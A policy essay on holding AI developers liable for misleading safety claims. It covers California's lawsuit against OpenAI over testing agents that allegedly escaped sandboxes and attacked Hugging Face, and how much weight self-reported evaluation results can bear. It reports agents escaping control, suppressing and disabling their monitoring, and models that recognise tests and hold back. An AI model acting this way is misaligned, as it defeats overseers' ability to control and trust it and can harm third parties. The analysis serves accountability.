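Governments can punish false safety claims without AI-specific laws. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) notes that fraud and consumer protection law already cover misleading statements about AI. In the law firm's view, the new state laws add a large, detailed record that investigators can compare with a company's public statements. Investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 129 percent from 2023 (which implies seven that year), according to a Cornerstone Research count cited by Cooley.

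California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it covers statements on any subject. To prove a "fraudulent" practice, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money, and the law has no exception for good faith. The state therefore has to prove less than it does under SB 53.

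### People v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

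The state calls several of OpenAI's assurances misleading:

- that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- that it monitored its models robustly;
- that it tested them in sandboxes secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage;
- that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight.

Against these, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not a list of 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

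Neither of the state's two claims is brought under SB 53. The law could still matter, because a company that breaks another statute may also be committing an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state had good reasons not to build its case on SB 53. The law's false-statement ban covers only catastrophic risk, and nobody reported harm on that scale at Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't apply to the attack. One likely reason is that amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

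In its summary of the case, the state objects to what OpenAI told the public about the conditions of its tests. It doesn't dispute any evaluation score or mention a system card. However, system cards also describe test conditions, such as whether a model had internet access. If the state wins on the sandbox assurances, other officials could use the same argument against a system card that describes a test falsely.

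The state has also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's report that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, as well as its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A court will need such evidence to decide whether the earlier assurances were misleading. But developers' lawyers may now treat every unflattering paragraph in a draft system card as potential evidence against the company.

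The state wants an order changing how OpenAI works, the return of money or profits gained through unfair practices, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each person who received a misleading assurance, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

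OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix misaligned behaviour, and will keep working with Bonta's office. METR's testimony to Congress gives some support to his claim that the problem is common. METR said many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). However, a weakness being common wouldn't excuse a misleading statement about it.

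No court has ruled on either claim. In the most recent public step, Bonta defended the lawsuit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

The investigation behind the case shows how hard it is to get evidence from a developer. The California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. If that is right, a government with legal power to demand documents still couldn't establish the basic facts before suing. Expertise is also scarce. A year earlier, Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) reported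 in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

### A case about rushed testing

Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI more directly concerns the quality of safety tests. The state alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, only one week of safety evaluation and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed".

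Florida is suing OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. The University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which its Attorney General says could total billions of dollars. Florida also wants the court to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting or failing to disclose ChatGPT's risks. Such an order would go further than SB 53's ban on false statements because it would also cover failures to disclose.

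Florida's lawyers can use the one week of safety testing as evidence that OpenAI had no good basis for what it told customers about safety, without having to persuade a court that a week is too short. These allegations are also untested.

### Which reporting failures a penalty can reach

Penalties for false statements work best when records can show that a statement was wrong, and they work badly against flawed testing that a developer reports truthfully.

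| Failure | Can a US penalty reach it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented result | Yes | Whether anyone finds out |
| Wrong model named | Yes, if the error is material | A reasonable, honest mistake |
| Broken promise in the safety framework | Yes, in California | Vague wording |
| Weak elicitation | Mostly not | A false claim about the effort |
| Favourable choice of test | Mostly not | A framework that names the test |
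| Omission | Mostly not | A half-truth, or a direct question |
| Mistaken judgement that risk is low | Rarely | Evidence that the firm didn't believe it |

If Alder reported 31 percent on a test it never ran, it couldn't claim good faith. Officials would still have to find out, most likely from an employee. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A public log of signed test results would also make results harder to fabricate.

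The wrong model name is harder to judge. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 named the wrong snapshot for some results but included a correction, which would make it hard to prove that readers were materially misled. Without the correction, the state could compare the card with the test logs, and Anthropic would have to argue that its mistake was reasonable.

Penalties for false or misleading statements mostly don't cover weak elicitation, because the published score is accurate. If Alder gave its model one attempt and no tools and reported the 12 percent it got, the statement would be true, and SB 53 sets no minimum effort for elicitation. But if Alder wrote that it "made extensive efforts to elicit the model's full abilities", it would be making a factual claim that logs showing one afternoon's work would contradict. Every detail that a developer enters in a template such as STREAM is also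 a factual claim, so templates increase the number of statements that penalties can apply to, and penalties discourage false entries.

In the EU, weak elicitation could itself breach the AI Act's requirement of state-of-the-art evaluation, and Article 101 allows fines for negligent breaches. The Commission would have to prove what the state of the art was at the time. Because experts disagree about how much elicitation effort is enough, it could probably win only against a developer that had made very little effort.

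Choosing an easy test is also usually lawful, because the American laws leave the choice to the developer. If Alder's framework promises to run SecureBio's virology test on every new model, and Alder substitutes an easier quiz without changing the framework, it has violated the framework and SB 53 allows a penalty. If the framework promises only "appropriate evaluations", Alder probably faces no penalty.

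Omissions are the hardest to classify. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under a central anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Courts don't have to read SB 53 the same way, although its ban also covers "misleading" statements. Alder's claim that its model scored below human experts was literally true, but it left out the helpful-only copy's score of 41 percent with web search. The state could call that a half-truth, but it would have no statement to challenge if Alder had published nothing about the test.

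Cooley cites Cruise, General Motors' former self-driving taxi business, as a warning about inconsistent records. In 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to federal regulators without mentioning the dragging. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Everything in the original report may have been accurate, but Cruise had a duty to report that crash and left out the most serious fact. Developers rarely have such a specific duty when they publish system cards.

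The law further protects judgements such as "the risk is very low". In *Omnicare* (2015), another securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they reached it. A developer that called a risk low after a week of testing, despite staff objections, would be more exposed to liability if it didn't disclose the testing time and the objections.

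Larger fines wouldn't penalize failures that these rules allow. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that disclosure changes conduct only when it comes with enforcement and performance standards. Random Lengths News reported that Newsom's expert panel has proposed that the state set such standards. If the legislature included a minimum level of elicitation in those standards, a developer that fell short would break the law even if it reported its weak test honestly.

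Until then, an official can narrow the gap by asking specific questions in writing. If she asks Alder for its highest score on the test under any conditions, Alder has to give the 41 percent, refuse to answer, or make a false statement that the Attorney General could act on. Refusing isn't a violation unless some law requires an answer, but it gives her a reason to doubt the score Alder reported.

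## How much weight a self-reported result can bear

An analyst will still have some doubts about a result after the checks described so far, and whether it is good enough depends on what she wants to use it for. A score that is much too weak as evidence to justify releasing a model can still be a good reason to ask the developer questions.

### How far a result should change her mind

She should start with how likely she thought the danger was before she read the card. *Odds* are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20 percent chance is the same as odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

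posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a reader's odds that the model is dangerous before she sees the result, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of getting that result from a dangerous model divided by the probability of getting it from a safe one. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more reassuring the result is.

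Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Alder's new model is dangerous, judging by what similar models can do. Alder's test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models, so the other 90 percent get a clean result. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, it gives the other 10 percent a clean result. The likelihood ratio is then 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, and a clean result lowers her odds from 0.25 to 0.028, a chance of about 3 percent. If Alder put less effort into the test and it catches only 40 percent of dangerous models, 60 percent get a clean result. The ratio is then 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, and the chance falls only to 14 percent. Alder could truthfully publish the sentence "The model did not reach our threshold" in both cases.

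A reader of a self-reported result needs to know the test's catch rate, meaning how often it detects a dangerous ability that is present. A developer can estimate this rate by running the test on a model already known to have the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's research lab, writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the rate. The estimate will be too high if the reference model behaves normally in tests but the new model recognises the tests and holds back. A low catch rate also delays the discovery of danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats this delay, measured in AI progress, as a separate problem from the chance of missing a dangerous system.

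The false-alarm rate also matters. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, which is no better than Alder's weak test. A developer that reported only the 90 percent success rate would make the team's failure seem far more reassuring than it is.

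### What the developer leaves out

These figures are for the case where Alder ran one test and reported it correctly. The table shows the chance that the model is dangerous in other cases, starting from the same 20 percent. Where Alder runs three tests, the tests' errors are independent.

| What Alder did | Each test catches 90% | Each test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ran one test and published the clean result | 3% | 14% |
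| Ran three tests, all clean, and published all three | Under 0.1% | 7% |
| Ran three tests and published only one that came out clean | 6% | 19% |
| Ran one test, but would have reported a fifth of alarms as clean | 7% | 16% |

In the third row, a dangerous model needs to pass only one of three tests, which it does 27 percent of the time if the tests are good and 94 percent of the time if they are weak. A clean result from a weak test should therefore barely change an analyst's estimate of whether the model is dangerous. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about AI-generated findings in science, similarly argues that favourable examples, however many there are, add no support for a claim if they would have turned up just as often had it been false.

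The fourth row covers both lies and honest errors, such as naming the wrong snapshot. If the test is weak, an audit that removed all of these would lower the chance only from 16 to 14 percent. Elicitation good enough to catch 90 percent of dangerous models would lower it from 16 to 7 percent, even without the audit. An analyst who can press a developer on only one point should therefore ask about elicitation effort when the test looks weak and about record-keeping when it looks strong.

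A developer's silence about a test is also evidence. Suppose half of all developers would have run the good test, and any developer that got an alarm would not report it. If Alder's card doesn't mention the test, the chance that its model is dangerous rises from 20 to 30 percent. If a rule required developers to list every test they ran, the analyst would know whether Alder had skipped the test or hidden the result.

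Firms have reasons to be selective about what they report. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. They also quote standard legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

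### Results that count against the developer

An alarm from the good test has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10, or 9, and raises the chance of danger from 20 to 69 percent. Even the weak test's alarm raises it to 50 percent.

When a developer sometimes hides bad news, its clean results become weaker evidence, but the alarms it publishes do not. If Alder suppresses a fifth of its alarms, true and false alike, both kinds fall by the same proportion, and a dangerous model is still 9 times as likely as a safe one to produce a published alarm. Alder also has every reason to look for a mistake before publishing an embarrassing result. If its checks removed half of the false alarms and none of the true ones, the ratio would be 18, and a model with a published alarm would have an 82 percent chance of being dangerous.

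A self-reported result that looks bad for the developer is more credible only if the developer did not welcome it. Anthropic gained nothing by reporting that Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests on computer tasks less often than the other models it tested. But the ability to find software vulnerabilities is both dangerous and a selling point, and Anthropic advertised Mythos 5.2 as its best model for that task. A firm may also apply an alarming label as a precaution, even if no test result was alarming.

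### Rare harms

For safety tests that count how often a model gives harmful answers, Kaur compares a dangerous model with an acceptable one that gives them half as often. The table applies Kaur's formulas to a 520-prompt test, again starting from a 20 percent chance that the tested model is the dangerous one.

| How often the dangerous model gives a harmful answer | Chance of danger after no harmful answers | Chance of danger after one harmful answer |
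|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 33% |

In the first row, the dangerous model would give about five harmful answers on average, so seeing only one is still evidence against danger. In the last row, neither model would be likely to give any, so a result with no harmful answers is almost no evidence of safety. At that rate, a developer would need about 46,000 prompts without a harmful answer to reduce the odds of the model being dangerous by a factor of ten. None of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has more than 2,100 prompts.

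Kaur assumes the harm rates, because almost no good estimates exist, and treats the prompts as independent. Prompts written from a few templates provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. If the analyst instead wants to know whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, one failure that others can reproduce is strong evidence, and no number of safe answers to routine prompts can outweigh it.

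### What each decision needs

Regulators might use a system card for at least five purposes. The checks they need to make before each use depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

| Decision | Checks needed first |
|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | That the card is the current version, and that the agency has authority over the subject |
| Ordering a test | Which model the developer tested, where its own test was weakest, and whether a new result would change what the agency does |
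| Ranking firms | Same questions, answer format, harness, attempts, safeguards and marking rules; a margin of error for the difference |
| Clearing a release | That the tested model is the one for sale; a measured catch rate; a full list of tests; an outsider's repeat test or inspection of the logs |
| Setting a legal threshold | Results from several firms under fixed conditions, evidence linking the score to real harm, and a way to revise the number |

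A self-reported result can justify opening an inquiry almost by itself. If the report's summary contradicts its body, an expected test is missing, or a result counts against the firm, the analyst doesn't have to know whether the score is right, because the inquiry would establish that. Bommasani and colleagues list this as a benefit of disclosure because it helps a government direct its limited enforcement staff. A clean result is not a reason to drop an inquiry that other evidence supports.

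Ordering an outside test makes the most sense where the developer's own test was weak. Suppose Alder's weak test came back clean, leaving a 14 percent chance of danger, and the agency has an outsider run a good test whose errors are unrelated to Alder's. The new test would raise an alarm about 21 percent of the time. The chance of danger would rise to 60 percent after an alarm or fall to 2 percent after a clean result, so either outcome could change the agency's decision. If Alder's own test had been good, the outside test would raise an alarm about 12 percent of the time, and four in five of those alarms would be false. SB 53 doesn't require outside tests, so a California agency may have to ask for one and rely on the developer to agree.

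Rankings need the most similar test conditions, which is why even Anthropic's and OpenAI's ExploitBench results couldn't settle whose model was better. Ranking firms by results also penalises those that improve their tests. If a fifth of a firm's models are dangerous and its test improves from catching 40 percent of them to catching 90 percent, the share of its models that raise alarms, including false ones, rises from 16 to 26 percent, although the models haven't changed. Casper and colleagues suggest a safer comparison, in which courts would compare a defendant's documentation with that of other developers. Judges would then look at what firms did to manage a risk, which is easier to compare than their scores.

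Approving a model for release requires the strongest evidence. According to a California Assembly analysis, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required audited risk assessments before release and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 does neither, so no California official formally approves models for release. But an agency that buys a model for its staff makes a similar decision.

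Kaur derives the evidence needed from the costs of error. If releasing a dangerous model would cost L times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds of danger are at most

1 / L

With L at 100, the chance of danger has to be below about 1 percent. One clean result from Alder's good test leaves it at 3 percent, so Alder would need two independent ones. With the weak test, it would need eight. Running the same test eight times wouldn't count, because each run would probably miss the same things. Clearance should also expire. The Center for Democracy & Technology, commenting on a draft of the California Report, points out that many small updates, none of which seems to deserve its own system card, can add up to a considerable change, and suggests updating reports at regular intervals.

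A legal threshold applies to every firm and is slow to change, so the evidence needed depends on what crossing it triggers. Casper and colleagues defend rough cut-offs, such as the amount of computing power used in training, for rules that only require paperwork, because the worst outcome is that a few firms fill in forms unnecessarily. A score used to ban a release would need much better support. The law would also have to specify the test's format, since a model's score can depend heavily on how it is asked to answer. Bommasani and colleagues want any threshold to come with a way to replace both the number and the measure.

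### Whether disclosure is enough

Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure places little burden on developers, because they already produce much of the information for their own use. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others adds that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", and it values SB 53 for the evidence the law will generate for later legislation. AEI likewise prefers transparency to detailed rules that the technology would make obsolete. Disclosure lets outsiders estimate a test's likelihood ratio, though it doesn't make the test better at catching dangerous models. How well they can estimate it depends on how much detail developers disclose. The Center for Democracy & Technology considers an overall rating such as "low" or "medium" of limited value by itself, and wants enough information for independent experts to repeat the tests.

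Americans for Responsible Innovation also calls SB 53 a good first step, but considers it "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. Besides the lack of verification, its brief criticises the law for setting no minimum standard and giving officials no emergency powers. A firm that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The brief also says the law would be hard to update if Congress copied it. California legislators can amend the law within a year or so, whereas Congress often takes many years to amend one.

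The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. The Carnegie report says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and the California Report says transparency alone is insufficient. They disagree mainly about whether a premature testing rule or a disclosure law without checks would be the longer-lasting mistake.

Casper and colleagues object to waiting for better evidence, because developers control much of the evidence and can delay regulation by withholding it. They argue that limited scientific evidence may be a good reason to postpone rules about what a developer may do with its systems, but is a reason to act sooner on rules about how the developer operates, such as duties to assess risks, keep records and give independent assessors access. Disclosure duties might deter some firms from running tests that could embarrass them, although the Center for Democracy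 & Technology expects firms to be more reluctant to skip a test if they have to disclose that they skipped it.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that roughly three in four Californians favoured mandatory testing of advanced models in a spring survey, and that nearly 30 countries backed a call for independent evaluations. But testing mandates could lock immature methods into law. A law that named SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro would have required firms to keep running the test after OpenAI found it broken. Officials might also treat a pass on a weak test as clearance, even though a clean result from a test like Alder's weak one leaves a 14 percent chance of danger.

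The worry applies much less to rules that leave the method open. A legislature could require firms to list every test they run, publish a catch rate for each and let an outsider rerun a sample, without specifying which tests to use. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let an agency update the standards. Neither solution helps if nobody can build a convincing reference model for the danger, because the catch rate would then be a guess even in an honest, audited report.

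### The tobacco comparison

The California Report uses the history of tobacco to argue for independent checks. In the early 1950s, outside researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in a South Dakota bill. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' internal evidence, and in 1998 the four largest companies agreed to a settlement with an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

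Tobacco companies would have denied that cigarettes were harmful whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio of their denials was about 1 and the denials carried almost no information. An AI developer's bare statement that its model is safe has the same weakness if the developer would have published it regardless of its test results. Weaker federal tobacco rules also overrode stronger state efforts, and the FRONTIER Act would similarly limit what states can require of AI developers.

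The comparison fails because the companies behave differently. AI developers publish some results that embarrass them, and Bommasani and colleagues note that many have acknowledged the need for transparency. An analyst would be wrong to ignore AI system cards on the basis of this comparison, because a firm's clean results have some value if it sometimes reports alarming ones.

Independent checks are harder for AI than they were for tobacco, and more important. Researchers could count deaths among smokers without the tobacco companies' help, but nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened. Outsiders also can't test an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, unless the developer gives them access. Bommasani and colleagues note that people could protect themselves by not smoking, but can't opt out of AI's effects on society. If a regulator clears a dangerous model based on a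 weak report, the victims may include people who never used it.
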